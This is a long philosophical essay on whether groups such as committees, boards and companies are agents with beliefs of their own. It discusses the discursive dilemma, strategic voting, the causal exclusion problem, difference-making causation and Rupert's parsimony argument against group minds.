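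Botting, in *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, uses a different test, known as entity realism, by which we may believe in things that we can manipulate. Physicists can aim a beam of electrons at a target, and a government can similarly tax, merge or dissolve a firm. Botting concludes that groups are entities on the same footing as individuals, but denies that a group can be an agent in its own right. His test supports the existence of firms, which few people doubt, but does not show that firms have beliefs.

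### Indispensable for whom?

Group agents would be indispensable *in principle* if no theory about individuals, however detailed, could explain the same facts. They would be indispensable *in practice* if such a theory were possible but nobody could construct or use it. Dennett's chess-playing computer illustrates the difference. Someone who knew everything about its circuits could in principle calculate its next move, but an opponent can predict the move far better by asking which one would help the computer win.

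List and Pettit claim that facts about groups are not "readily" restated as facts about individuals, which suggests that group agents are indispensable in practice. This kind of indispensability depends on what the person explaining knows. An economist who knows only a firm's prices may need to treat it as one agent, but a historian with access to its files does not. It would be strange if whether the firm has beliefs depended on who had read its files. Practical need is therefore a good reason to keep using a model, but a weaker reason to believe in everything it describes.

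Himmelreich shows that part of this disagreement is about what it takes for something to exist. People who accept Quine's test can still disagree about which theory is best. Those who prefer the theory with the fewest commitments reject group agents as soon as a paraphrase is available, while those who prefer the theory that gives the most understanding may still accept them.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, a critic of group agency, uses a different test, which Himmelreich calls the truthmaker view. Ludwig asks what makes a sentence true. "We insulted the host" may be true because two guests deliberately talked as if the host were not in the room. The sentence describes what they did together, but their individual actions are enough to make it true, so Ludwig sees no need for a group agent. Showing that no other model matches one that treats firms as agents would not persuade Ludwig, because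 he would still ask what makes the model's statements true.

### Roth's practical version

The argument that Roth finds in Pettit is practical in the sense that it starts from the members' need to keep their group's decisions consistent, not from what investigators can manage in practice. A political party with contradictory policies, for example, would be ridiculed. The explanatory version starts from a social scientist's need to account for what the group does.

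Roth argues that the practical version fits badly with the discursive dilemma. He imagines three colleagues at a Chicago airport who will take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. As with the employees and their guard, each doubts a different condition, so under premise-based voting they board a train that none of them thinks they should take. The gap between group and members, which was supposed to be evidence of a separate mind, seems to make each member act irrationally.

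This doesn't weaken the explanatory version, because a social scientist can accept that people in groups sometimes act irrationally. But the practical version has to show someone why collective consistency is necessary. If it has to show the group, the argument assumes the group mind it was meant to establish. If it has to show one of the travellers, that traveller must have a good reason to board. Perhaps each of them wants the group to stick to its own reasoning. Boarding then makes sense because of what each traveller wants, which weakens the case for a further mind. So the discursive dilemma is more useful to the explanatory version, which still needs a theory strong enough to support it.

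Roth also asks whether a group can intend anything if its members remain free to refuse. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has normally settled the matter, and does not decide again on Saturday morning. But Pettit says it is up to each person whether to act for the group. If a department resolves to complain to its chair, and it is still up to one member, Andre, whether to deliver the complaint, the department does not seem to have settled anything. It might predict that somebody will deliver the complaint, but that is not a commitment, because we revise a prediction when it fails, whereas someone who intends to do something tries another way. Roth suggests that members can act directly on a group's intention, without first deciding whether to do so.

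List's definition of an agent does not require this much. A firm that replaces an employee who refuses an order still acts in pursuit of its goals, and a theory of prices only has to assume that firms act this way.

### Moen's case that group agents explain worse

Moen argues that explaining behavior by appeal to group agents is unnecessary and misleading. List and Pettit describe a group's members as its "eyes and ears", which supply it with information about the world. But unlike eyes, members have their own aims and can misreport what they see.

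His main example is a university committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, which requires being both a good researcher (*p*) and a good teacher (*q*). The members have the same pattern of opinions as the three judges, and the committee uses premise-based voting. If everyone votes sincerely, the committee grants tenure, although B and C think it should not. If B cares only about preventing this, B can vote against *p* despite believing it.

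| | *p* (good researcher) | *q* (good teacher) | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes and votes | yes | yes | yes |
| B believes | yes | no | no |
| B votes | **no** | no | – |
| C believes and votes | no | yes | no |
| Committee | no | yes | no |

The committee now holds that the candidate is not a good researcher, although two of its three members believe the opposite. C could have achieved the same result by voting against *q*. In Moen's version both of them misreport. This is safer, because the candidate would get tenure if each relied on the other to misreport.

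Someone who treated the committee as a rational agent would wrongly expect it to follow the evidence about the candidate's research, but knowing what B wanted would have let them predict the result. Moen concludes that the members control what the committee believes, not the procedure that was supposed to give it a mind of its own.

Moen claims more generally that the members' priorities determine the outcome, whichever procedure they use. Members who care only about the conclusion reject tenure whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion. Dietrich and List had already proved a general version of this part of the claim.

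The other part is weaker. Moen says that members who care about the reasons will grant tenure under either procedure, because B will vote yes in a direct vote on tenure so that the committee affirms the candidate's research. But granting tenure also commits the committee to the view that the candidate is a good teacher, which B rejects. B would vote this way only if B cared about the finding on research and not the one on teaching.

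Misreporting can even lead a group to deny something that all its members believe. Moen imagines a three-member party that will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions only if emissions cause global warming, the cuts will not harm the economy, and they will not intolerably restrict liberty. The members, A, B and C, all accept that emissions cause warming. B doubts the claim about the economy, C doubts the one about liberty, and both oppose the cuts. B and C are unsure how the others will vote, so they vote against all three claims, and the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. The evidence was easy to find and everyone had found it, so we cannot explain the party's error as we would explain an honest mistake.

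The example depends heavily on the members' uncertainty. If B knew how C would vote, B could block the cuts just by voting against the claim about liberty, and the party would go on accepting that emissions cause warming. Moen shows that this kind of failure is possible but offers no evidence of how often it happens in real committees.

### Groups as fictional agents

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen argues that individuals can also control a group by choosing what it votes on. If B sets the committee's agenda and calls a vote only on tenure, the committee refuses it. If B instead calls votes on research and teaching, and everyone votes sincerely, the committee grants tenure. List and Pettit take these different results from the same opinions as a sign that the group is making up its own mind, while Moen attributes them to B's choice of agenda.

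Moen says that whichever way the committee decides, we can understand the outcome as what B, the person setting the agenda, wanted. If the committee refuses tenure, B must have cared about the conclusion, and if it grants tenure, B must have cared about research. Because this explanation can fit either result afterwards, it does not predict anything. To do better than the group-agent model, it needs independent evidence of what B wanted, such as an email or B's record on earlier committees.

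Moen infers that group agents are at best useful fictions. We can say that the committee "believes" the candidate to be a poor researcher, as long as we understand that individuals produced this verdict for their own reasons. Pettit objects that if we can reliably interpret something as an agent, its agency is not fictional. He and List often compare a group's members to a person's neurons. We cannot understand people by studying neurons one at a time, and they think the same is true of groups and individuals. Moen answers that group members, unlike neurons, have strategies, so when a group puzzles us, we can look for what its members were trying to achieve.

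The contrast is real, but it shows only that a group's members sometimes provide a better explanation than the group does, not that every model of a group as an agent is a fiction. Whether that is enough to make the group's beliefs unreal depends on the principle of parsimony, which Moen applies throughout.

### Can groups make honesty pay?

Moen relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If a decision has at least three possible outcomes, every procedure that does not make one person a dictator is open to manipulation. Dietrich and List proved a similar result for judgments on connected propositions. But a procedure counts as open to manipulation if a member could change the result by misreporting in some possible situation, even if none of the actual members would want to. The realist needs only a *strategy-proof* procedure, which is one where no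 member can ever do better by misreporting, given what the members care about.

List and Pettit describe two ways to achieve this. One is to fit the procedure to the members' concerns. If everyone on the tenure committee cares only about the conclusion, they can vote directly on tenure, and nobody gains by misreporting. If everyone cares about the premises, they can vote on those. Moen replies that the members' priorities then still determine the result. List and Pettit acknowledge a further, more practical difficulty. If different members care about different propositions, the only procedures that still work are useless, because they either let one member dictate the result or can overrule a unanimous group.

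The other way is to change what members care about, so that they want the group to reason honestly. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which people admire colleagues who say what they think and disapprove of those who vote tactically. Moen doubts this would work, because members would need to know one another's sincere opinions and would also have to disapprove of misreporting that gets most of them what they want. In the tenure case, B and C are the majority, and neither has a reason to reproach the other. Devotion to the group isn't enough either, because B might vote against *p* in the sincere belief that appointing this candidate would damage the university.

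Moen concedes that if members preferred to vote honestly on every proposition, the procedure would determine what the group believes, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. His case against realism therefore depends on how people actually behave. A judge who has to publish reasons that a higher court will examine may face consequences for denying an obvious fact, while a committee member who votes in secret may not.

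He may have conceded too much. Even when members vote honestly, we can explain the verdict by their opinions and the rule for combining them. If they vote honestly because they want the group to reason well, Roth's point about the travellers applies to them too. Honest voting would make the group-agent model a better predictor, but not the only explanation.

### Conflict inside a person

A realist can also reply that people are no better than groups in this respect. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen considers Linda, who denies that emissions cause global warming because she does not want to consume less. She would accept the evidence if it had no bearing on her way of life. Her belief goes wrong much as the party's did, but nobody concludes that she is not an agent.

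Moen replies that Linda has no smaller agents inside her who misreport their beliefs to get their way. He discusses Thomas Schelling's work on self-control and an economic model by Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin that represents a person as a far-sighted planner and several short-sighted "doers". He thinks both describe strategies that a whole person uses, such as closing your eyes to avoid being tempted by cake, rather than separate agents with beliefs of their own.

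Rovane (2014) thinks the contrast between people and groups is less sharp. She holds that rational unity always takes effort and will, and that people can achieve it within a group, a whole human life, or only part of one. If she is right, a person also has to work to hold a single consistent view, and sometimes failing to do so does not disqualify a group from being an agent.

Moen can accept much of this and still point out that we can ask B what B really thinks about the candidate, whereas there is nobody inside Linda to ask. That gives investigators an extra source of explanation for groups, but it does not show that groups are harder than people to understand as agents, which is what Moen needs if group-agent models are to explain worse. He says groups are subject to strategic misreporting on top of the ordinary sources of error. But groups can also correct errors in ways a person thinking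 alone cannot, such as when a colleague objects or an auditor checks the figures. If these checks remove more errors than misreporting adds, a well-run firm could be easier to predict as a single agent than many of the people who work for it.

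## Can a group's attitude explain an outcome that its members' attitudes already explain?

Imagine a company whose nine directors decide by majority vote. They vote seven to two to offer to buy a supplier, and the company's lawyer sends the offer. One explanation of the offer is that the board had decided to buy the supplier. A longer explanation describes how each director voted and why, the voting rule, the minutes, and the lawyer's wish to do her job properly. If the longer explanation leaves nothing out, it is hard to see what the board's decision could add to it.

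### The exclusion problem

Philosophers first met this difficulty in the debate about minds and brains. Suppose a man raises his arm because he intends to. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then some state of his brain is enough to raise the arm, and this is presumably the state that realises the intention. Jaegwon Kim argued that the intention then causes the movement only if it is identical with that brain state. He relied on an *exclusion principle*: if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.

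The same reasoning applies to the board. Given the rules, the directors' and the lawyer's thoughts and actions were enough to produce the offer, and the board's decision supervenes on those thoughts and actions. So either the decision is nothing more than them, or it causes nothing. *Mapping higher-level causal efficacy* (2021) describes this as a dilemma between identity and redundancy, and as a prominent reply to philosophers who think groups have causal powers of their own.

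A realist might answer that the offer had two sufficient causes, as a death does when two members of a firing squad both hit their target. But the soldiers' shots are independent, so we can ask whether the victim would have died if only one of them had fired. There is no similar case in which the same seven directors vote yes and the board doesn't approve the offer, because under the board's rule those votes guarantee approval.

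Kim's principle also creates a problem for the sceptic. The directors' beliefs supervene on their brains, so if the principle rules out the board's decision as a cause, it rules out the directors' beliefs too. A sceptic who explains the offer by the directors' beliefs therefore needs a separate reason to exempt individual minds, but not group minds, from the argument. Rupert has one, which concerns states that realise other states within a single domain, but it does not follow from Kim's principle.

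### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed in 1990 that a higher-level property can explain an event without competing with the lower-level cause. One of their examples is a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke the bond that gave way first. The boiling also explains the crack, because at that temperature it was nearly certain that some molecule would strike hard enough in the right place. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that some electrical process will carry out an instruction.

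This *program explanation* gives information that the story about the molecule leaves out. The flask would have broken even if that molecule had been elsewhere, but someone who knew only which molecule broke the bond might not realize this. Similarly, a colleague would have sent the offer if the lawyer had been ill, because the board had decided to buy. Someone who knew only what the lawyer did that morning might think that the offer would not have been sent without her.

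Jackson and Pettit accept that the molecule causes the break, and that the temperature only ensures that some molecule will do so. This makes their account compatible with Kim's principle, but it also limits how much the account helps a realist. Rupert requires a group's state to help cause particular events, and a property that only guarantees that a cause is present may not meet that requirement.

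In 2014 Pettit argued from invariance, selection and interaction that group agents are more than theoretical conveniences. The argument from invariance is the closest to program explanation. A company can pursue the same aim even as the people who carry it out are replaced, so we can infer from its aim what would have happened with other people in their places.

An organisation recruits, instructs and replaces people according to how well they serve its purposes, so its aims may explain why its members act as they do. A company's aim of securing its supplies, for example, may explain why it has a purchasing department and why the people there spend their days chasing suppliers. But other people do the recruiting and instructing, so a sceptic can explain the department by what the managers who set it up were trying to achieve.

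Interaction is about how outsiders deal with a group. The supplier's owners can negotiate with the company, hold it to its offer, and sue it for breaking its word without finding out what any director thinks. This is an advantage of treating the company as an agent, but a fictionalist can accept it, since a contract binds any company that the courts treat as a party to it, whether or not the company has a mind.

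### Causes that make a difference

Invariance bears most directly on the exclusion problem, and List and the philosopher Peter Menzies had already made a similar idea precise. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, they argue that Kim's principle often picks out the wrong cause. They discuss experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach. From these recordings, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for.

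The useful signal was the average firing rate, and many sequences of firings produce the same average. So many firing patterns can realise the same intention. Kim's principle implies that the exact firing pattern caused the monkey to reach. Yet if the pattern had been slightly different but the intention the same, the monkey would have reached for the same target.

Stephen Yablo illustrated the point with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson is enough to make the target red, and so enough to make the pigeon peck. But if we say it pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest it would have ignored a scarlet one.

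List and Menzies turn this into a definition. The presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

- If *F* were present, *G* would be present.
- If *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

We evaluate these by looking at the situations most similar to the actual one, including some in which *F* is present in a slightly different way. Suppose that a drug cures everyone who takes at least 150mg and nobody who takes less, and that a patient takes exactly 150mg and recovers. The cause, or difference-maker, was a dose of at least 150mg. It was not a dose of more than 50mg, because 100mg would have failed, or a dose of exactly 150mg, because the patient would also have recovered after 200mg.

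Kim would reply that by causation he means production, in which one thing actually brings another about. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained this notion clearly. If production just means reliable sufficiency, it is not causation, since a man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill is not the reason. That objection defeats one account of production, and a sceptic could offer a better one. The sceptic could also say that the two counterfactuals describe what we would have to change to get a different result, which is not quite the same as what brought the result about.

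### When a state excludes its realiser

Suppose that causes are difference-makers and that a higher-level state makes a difference to some outcome. List and Menzies prove that whether the state's realiser also causes the outcome depends on what happens in the closest situations where the state is present but has a different realiser.

If the outcome would not occur in any of those situations, the causal relation is *realisation-sensitive*, and the state and its realiser are both causes. If the outcome would still occur in at least some of them, the relation is *realisation-insensitive*, and only the higher-level state is a cause. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion* because it reverses the direction of Kim's argument. Exclusion can also run upwards. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the target's being crimson would make the difference, not its being red.

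So whether a higher-level state is a cause depends on the system, and philosophers cannot settle it just by analysing the concept of causation. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to this account and develops an alternative from Yablo's work. His discussion casts doubt on List and Menzies's claim that the exclusion principle is false for difference-makers. If he is right, a state and its realiser can never both be causes in this sense, and the only question is which of them is.

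The nine directors can vote in 2⁹ = 512 patterns. At least five of them vote yes in 256 of these, so under majority rule the board accepts in half of the patterns. If the board required unanimity, it would accept in only one.

The actual vote was seven to two. In the most similar situations without that exact pattern of votes, one director votes differently, so the result is six to three or eight to one. The board still accepts the proposal and the lawyer still sends the offer, so the exact pattern made no difference to the offer. But the lawyer would have sent nothing if the board had rejected the proposal. By List and Menzies's test, therefore, the board's acceptance caused the offer, and the pattern of votes that realised it did not.

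No single director's vote made a difference either, since any one of the seven could have voted no without changing the result. The same is true of 130 of the 256 accepting patterns, those with at least six yes votes.

The other 126 patterns are five-to-four votes. The exact pattern is not a difference-maker in these cases either, because one of the four opponents could have voted yes and the offer would still have gone out. But with the other votes held fixed, there would have been no offer if any one of the five supporters had voted no. The result therefore shows that the full list of nine votes is more specific than the cause, not that group decisions replace individual votes as causes.

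Under a unanimity rule, any changed vote would prevent the offer. Acceptance and the exact pattern of votes would then both be difference-makers, and a reductionist could say that they are the same. But this depends on how finely we describe the realiser. Nine directors who all vote yes may have different reasons, and may vote by raising a hand or sending an email. If we include such details, a unanimous decision also has many possible realisers, and the exact one makes no difference to the offer.

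### When social science should look above the individual

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, apply this reasoning to the social sciences. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that describing the individuals sometimes misses the properties that matter for an explanation. They call for a holistic explanation when three conditions hold: the system has a higher level of description that supervenes on facts about individuals, many different individual-level arrangements can realise its higher-level properties, and the regularity to be explained is robust to changes in those arrangements.

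Suppose that democracies rarely go to war with one another. Millions of different combinations of voters, parties and officials can make a country a democracy, and if the regularity holds whichever combination a country has, a list of individuals will not explain it well. But if a coup succeeds only because one general changes sides, and might have failed with another general in his place, a good explanation has to mention him. List and Spiekermann find examples of both kinds in research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

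The position is more moderate than "holism" might suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses the term for both the view that holist explanations are indispensable and the view that they do not always need an account of the individuals involved. The conditions support the first view more directly than the second, because finding out whether a regularity is robust requires knowing how individuals could have behaved differently and what would have followed.

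Under majority rule, the board meets the conditions. Its acceptance is a state that 256 patterns of votes can realise, and the link between acceptance and the offer holds across all of them.

### "At least five voted yes"

The sceptic has a simple answer. Nobody who explains the offer by the directors' votes has to list all nine. It is enough to say that at least five of them voted yes, and this is exactly as robust as saying that the board accepted. Here is how the candidates compare after the vote of seven to two:

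| Candidate cause | If present, would the offer go out? | If absent, would there be no offer? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern of votes | yes | no, one changed vote leaves a majority |
| One supporter's yes vote | yes | no, the vote would be six to three |
| The board accepted | yes | yes |
| At least five directors voted yes | yes | yes |

"At least five voted yes" does not mention a group mind. In the drug example, the cause of the recovery was "at least 150mg", which is less specific than the exact dose, but nobody would infer that the patient swallowed something besides a dose. Similarly, the board example shows that the cause of the offer was less specific than the exact votes, but it does not follow that the cause was a different kind of thing from votes.

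List and Menzies's own result confirms that the count and the acceptance do not compete as explanations. As long as majority rule stays in place, the board accepts if and only if at least five directors vote yes. There is no nearby situation in which the board accepts with fewer than five yes votes, so downwards exclusion cannot occur. Both descriptions identify a difference-maker, and the sceptic can say that it is the same one.

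The board's acceptance reduces to a count of votes, like the approval of a three-member committee. Moen makes this point about any group that decides strictly by majority. But the board's acceptance still passes the difference-making test, so a state can pass that test without being irreducible in List and Pettit's sense.

A realist could object that "at least five voted yes" is not really about individuals. No director has the property of being at least five, and the count matters only because of a rule and because these nine people hold an office. *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (2021) makes a related point, that the explanations usually called individualist span several levels and so do not belong to an "individual level". This is a good reason to stop describing the dispute as a contest between levels, but it does not help the realist much, because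 a sceptic about group minds can also mention rules, offices and totals. Only an individualist who insisted on explaining everything by listing particular people would have to give them up.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016) gives a further reason to doubt that we can use difference-making to choose between descriptions. It examines a closely related theory, interventionism, on which a cause is something we could change to change the effect. Interventionists favour high-level explanations because these are "proportional", or neither too specific nor too general. Franklin-Hall argues that we cannot use proportionality, exactly as they define it, to choose between levels.

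The board example shows how this might happen. Suppose we compare the actual pattern of votes with only one alternative, in which all nine directors vote no. The actual pattern leads to an offer and the alternative does not, so the exact pattern looks like a difference-maker. It fails to be one only if we also consider the patterns in between. List and Menzies have a reason to consider them, since changing one vote departs less from what happened than changing seven. But then the case for the higher level depends on their judgment of which situations are similar, and that judgment cannot come from the two counterfactuals.

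### Voting, delegation and precedent

So far only the votes have varied, but real companies also reach decisions through other procedures. The board might let the chief executive approve purchases below a certain price. Or it might have resolved years ago to buy any important supplier that gets into financial trouble, so that the lawyer prepares an offer without anyone making a new decision. Neither case involves five directors voting yes, but in both we would say that the company had decided to buy.

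This is a better case for the realist. Suppose the chief executive had authority to make the offer, and would have made it if the directors had run out of time and left the item off their agenda. Then the company might still have made the offer without five yes votes. The company's decision is therefore still a difference-maker, but the vote count is not. This is another case of downwards exclusion, with "at least five voted yes" as the excluded realiser.

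The argument works only if, in the most similar situation without five yes votes, the board did not vote. If the directors voted the proposal down in that situation, the chief executive would have respected their decision and there would have been no offer. List and Menzies accept that context and each discipline's customs help determine which variations to consider. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a causal relation to hold when people's information or relative costs change. A researcher who compares hundreds of companies will let the procedure vary, while someone writing the history of this meeting will hold it fixed. They can both be right about what made the difference, given their different comparisons, but their being right cannot settle whether the company has a mind.

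The sceptic can also give a more general description: "someone with authority under the company's rules approved the purchase". This covers a yes vote by at least five directors, approval by the chief executive, and an old resolution that applied to the purchase, and it still mentions only people, rules and records. The sceptic could instead list these routes, but the list wouldn't show what they have in common and would grow with every new procedure.

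The realist may suspect that this tacitly reintroduces the group's attitude, since approving something under the company's rules means making it the company's decision. A similar worry arises about Sylvan's judges, who accept a verdict "as the view of the court". But authority here is a legal status. A will can be valid because the testator signed it before witnesses or, in some places, because the testator wrote it by hand. Validity is then a single status with several possible realisers, and it affects who inherits, but nobody takes it for a mental state.

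*Mapping higher-level causal efficacy* recommends another strategy to critics of irreducible group agents. They should grant that groups are causes, then trace how groups produce their effects through individuals and the structures around them. In the example, every route to the offer passes through the lawyer. She sends it because she believes she has valid instructions, and would not send it otherwise. Her belief is as robust as the company's decision, because it too would be present after a vote, an approval by the chief executive, or the discovery of an old resolution.

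The lawyer's belief can differ from the company's decision when something goes wrong. Suppose the directors reject the purchase by five votes to four, but the secretary records that they approved it. The lawyer then sends the offer. To explain why she sent it, we have to look at the minutes and at what she believed when she read them. Moen reports that Dennett makes a similar point about computers. We normally expect the letter L to appear when someone presses the L key, but if someone has spilled water on the keyboard, we can tell that the key no longer works only by knowing about the keyboard's physical parts.

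Occasional errors do not show that the company's decision is never a cause. Neurons also misfire, and List and Menzies do not conclude from this that intentions cause nothing. But the lawyer's belief is an individual's mental state, and it is part of the causal chain leading to the outcome whichever procedure the company uses. A realist who relies on variation in procedure has ruled out one summary of the members' behaviour, "at least five voted yes", but has not shown that every other summary must fail.

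### Robustness without a mind

Even if the realist could overcome all these difficulties, and some state of the company predicted its behaviour better than any manageable description of its members, that would not make the state a belief or an intention. The temperature of the water in the flask is robust to changes in the water's molecules, and a traffic jam can persist after every car in it has been replaced. List and Spiekermann do not mention minds in their conditions, which apply equally well to the shape of a social network or a country's being a democracy. The conditions identify a useful coarse description, and we can sometimes measure how useful it is.

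A group belief requires a richer pattern of behavior than a single vote. Suppose that the company wants a secure supply of steel and believes that its supplier is about to fail. If it learns that the supplier's finances are sound, it should lose interest in the purchase. If it learns that a competitor is also bidding, it should raise its offer, and if it loses the auction, it should look for steel elsewhere. Attributing these two attitudes to the company lets us predict all of this, which we couldn't do from knowing only that at least five directors voted yes on Tuesday. The attitudes may remain predictive even after the company has replaced its directors and changed its procedures. This is much better evidence for a group state than the robustness of a single vote.

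For a functionalist like List, a state that plays this role *is* a belief, so a company that behaves this way has beliefs. The sceptic can agree that something plays the role and ask what it is. When news of the rival bid arrives, someone reads it, works out what it means for the purchase, and tells the directors, who meet again. The company's response is intelligent because these people think about the news. If the company's belief consists in what they believe and how they pass it on, it may still be real. This is the redundant realist's view, and it accepts the identity that Kim offered as one way out of the exclusion problem.

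A company can follow a policy that none of its present members adopted, but this doesn't seem to show that the company has a belief of its own. Suppose a company never borrows money because its founder ruled it out forty years ago. Nobody remembers why, and the finance staff simply follow the manual. The policy explains much of what the company does, and it would survive the replacement of the entire staff. Yet it hardly looks like a belief that borrowing is unwise, because it stays the same when interest rates fall and the old reasons no longer apply. If an employee notices the change and persuades the directors to revise the manual, the employee and the directors are the ones responding to the evidence. The realist would have a stronger case if a company's policy kept adjusting sensibly to evidence scattered among its departments, although no one in any of them had ever weighed that evidence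 as a whole.

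## What is the parsimony argument against group mental states?

Rupert imagines that Microsoft has hired a woman named Sally. She received a letter offering her a job, has a key to an office on the company's campus, and is paid from an account in Microsoft's name. If Microsoft has intentions, they ought to help explain facts like these. But the members of a hiring committee each voted to make the offer, people in human resources passed on the decision, and somebody sent the letter. Rupert thinks that what these people thought and did, together with the physical things they used, explains all of it, which would leave nothing for an intention of Microsoft's own to explain.

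He turns this into an argument with two premises:

1. If nobody can show that the cognitive states of groups do distinctive work in causal explanations, and we have no independent reason to believe in such states, then we should tentatively conclude that there are none.
2. Nobody can show that they do such work, and we have no independent reason to believe in them.

It follows that we should tentatively conclude that groups have no cognitive states.

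Explanatory work is "distinctive" here if the members' own states do not already do it. The clause about independent reasons allows for things we know about in other ways. Someone with a headache has good reason to believe she has one, even if a doctor can leave it out when explaining why she lay down. The conclusion is tentative because the second premise is a judgment about present evidence.

### How the argument developed

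Rupert gave the core of the argument in a 2005 paper about courts, companies and labour unions. These bodies produce documents such as judicial opinions and press releases. He argued that each step in writing or using them involves either an ordinary physical process or some person's mental state. He also held that a group cannot have mental states unless it has a mind. Szanto accepts this condition but defends group minds.

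In *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011), Rupert examined two arguments for group mental states, one based on effects that no individual intended and the other on similarities between how groups and individuals function. He also discussed a general argument from Ockham's razor. By then he was claiming that individuals' cognitive states and the physical structures around them seem to explain every relevant case completely.

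Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, reject his appeal to simplicity but describe how such an explanation of a new Microsoft operating system might go. It would begin with executives who believe the company needs a new system and want one within three years. It would then cover the programmers' beliefs about programming languages and deadlines, their emails and meetings, the computers they use, and the rules that divide the work among departments. The list would be enormous, but it would not include any beliefs or intentions of Microsoft itself.

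In *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014), Rupert added the clause about independent reasons in response to an objection. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), he restated the argument as one about choosing between scientific models and posed a dilemma for realists. If they don't connect a group's cognitive processes to its members' psychology, those processes are mysterious and science becomes less unified. If they do, they have to describe the members' states anyway, so the group's states are unnecessary.

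### Judges and birds

The 2019 paper also gives a new example, in which all the judges of an appellate court vote to uphold a criminal conviction although none of them believes the accused is guilty. Since no judge holds that belief, a realist might say that the court itself does. But each judge has some reason for voting that way. One may feel bound by precedent, another may fear a riot if the accused goes free, and a third may favour premise-based voting. Rupert argues that once we know these reasons, we know why the court upheld the conviction.

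The example is a little unfair to realists, because appeal courts usually consider whether a trial was lawful, not whether the accused committed the crime. It would be more plausible to ascribe to the court the belief that the conviction should stand. But every judge who voted to uphold the conviction may believe that too, which makes the court's belief look even more redundant.

Rupert complains that List and Pettit argue against a "straw individualism" that can explain a verdict only by what each judge thinks about the case itself. Judges also have opinions about how their court should decide cases. A judge may think that the law as written favours the accused, but that the court should follow earlier rulings and decide the other way. An individualist can use this second opinion to explain a verdict that the judge would otherwise reject.

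Some philosophers doubt that simplicity is a reliable guide in science. "Ockham's razor" names several different principles, and in *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) takes the central question to be when and why parsimony matters. Rupert thinks he can do without a general principle. On his view, we can take each case separately, find out why the judges voted as they did, and so explain the decision without mentioning a belief of the court's. This avoids a dispute about simplicity, but it shows only that one good explanation leaves out the group's belief. We still need a further principle to conclude that the court has no such belief.

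Courts and companies are everyday examples, so Rupert also looks for evidence from cognitive science. Groups of animals often spread out over feeding sites roughly in proportion to the food at each. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, about 80% of the animals go to the first. We might describe the group as solving the problem of how to eat the food efficiently, and look for a cognitive state of the group that explains its success.

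Rupert replies that an individual great tit does something similar over time, dividing its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. If a hundred such birds each spend 80% of their time at the richer site and choose independently, we should expect to find about 80 there at any moment, and usually between 72 and 88. The group's distribution follows from adding up the choices each bird has learned to make.

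His explanation does not fit every species so easily. Goldstone and Gureckis (2009) describe an experiment by Godin and Keenleyside, who dropped larvae into the two ends of a tank of cichlid fish at ratios of 1:1, 2:1 or 5:1. The fish quickly divided between the ends in roughly the same ratio as the food. They did so before many of them had caught any larvae and before most had caught food at both ends, so they could not have been matching their visits to what each had already eaten at the two ends.

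Goldstone and Gureckis conclude that the group has "a mind of its own", or at least a simple ability to solve problems. They add that a single animal cannot match a distribution of food because it can be in only one place at a time. But a single great tit can do so over many visits. The cichlids don't establish a group mind either, since each fish might see where larvae are falling or leave an end of the tank that looks crowded. That explanation would involve interaction as well as separate habits, but it would still be at the level of the members.

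Rupert is less convincing when he says that the group's distribution plays no causal-explanatory role, since in the next sentence he grants that it helps explain why the animals eat the food efficiently. The animals' individual choices cause the distribution, but a bird's memory of a feeding site has causes too, and we do not conclude that the memory explains nothing. He would do better to say that an arrangement of animals in space is not a cognitive state. Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies more generally to such examples. When we say that a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the solution, even if none of them could have done it alone.

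### Would the same reasoning eliminate people?

The best-known objection to the argument is that, like Kim's exclusion principle, it threatens individual minds too. If a complete explanation in terms of employees makes Microsoft's intentions surplus, then a complete explanation in terms of neurons should make the employees' intentions surplus as well. Nobody has a complete neural explanation yet, but one seems possible in principle. Since it would be absurd to conclude that employees have no intentions, something must be wrong with the argument.

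Rupert attributes this objection to the philosopher Bryce Huebner and to Goldstone and Gureckis, but Goldstone and Gureckis make a milder claim. They observe that cognitive scientists do not insist on explaining all behaviour by the activity of single neurons, although neurons ultimately produce it, and they recommend the same attitude to groups. They see no competition between levels, and think that cells, people and companies can all be useful units of description.

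Rupert has two replies. The first is that each of us has first-person evidence of having mental states. His first premise allows for independent reasons of this kind, so his argument against group mental states does not apply to individual people. He concedes that introspection is unreliable, and cites psychological research showing that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. But someone can be wrong about why she chose a job and still be right that she has thoughts.

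Rupert supports this reply with two theories of how we understand other people. According to the first, we imagine ourselves in their position and see what we would decide, which requires some access to our own states. According to the second, we apply an everyday theory of beliefs and desires to everyone, including ourselves. The success of this theory is then evidence, he says, that individuals have cognitive states, even if introspection is not.

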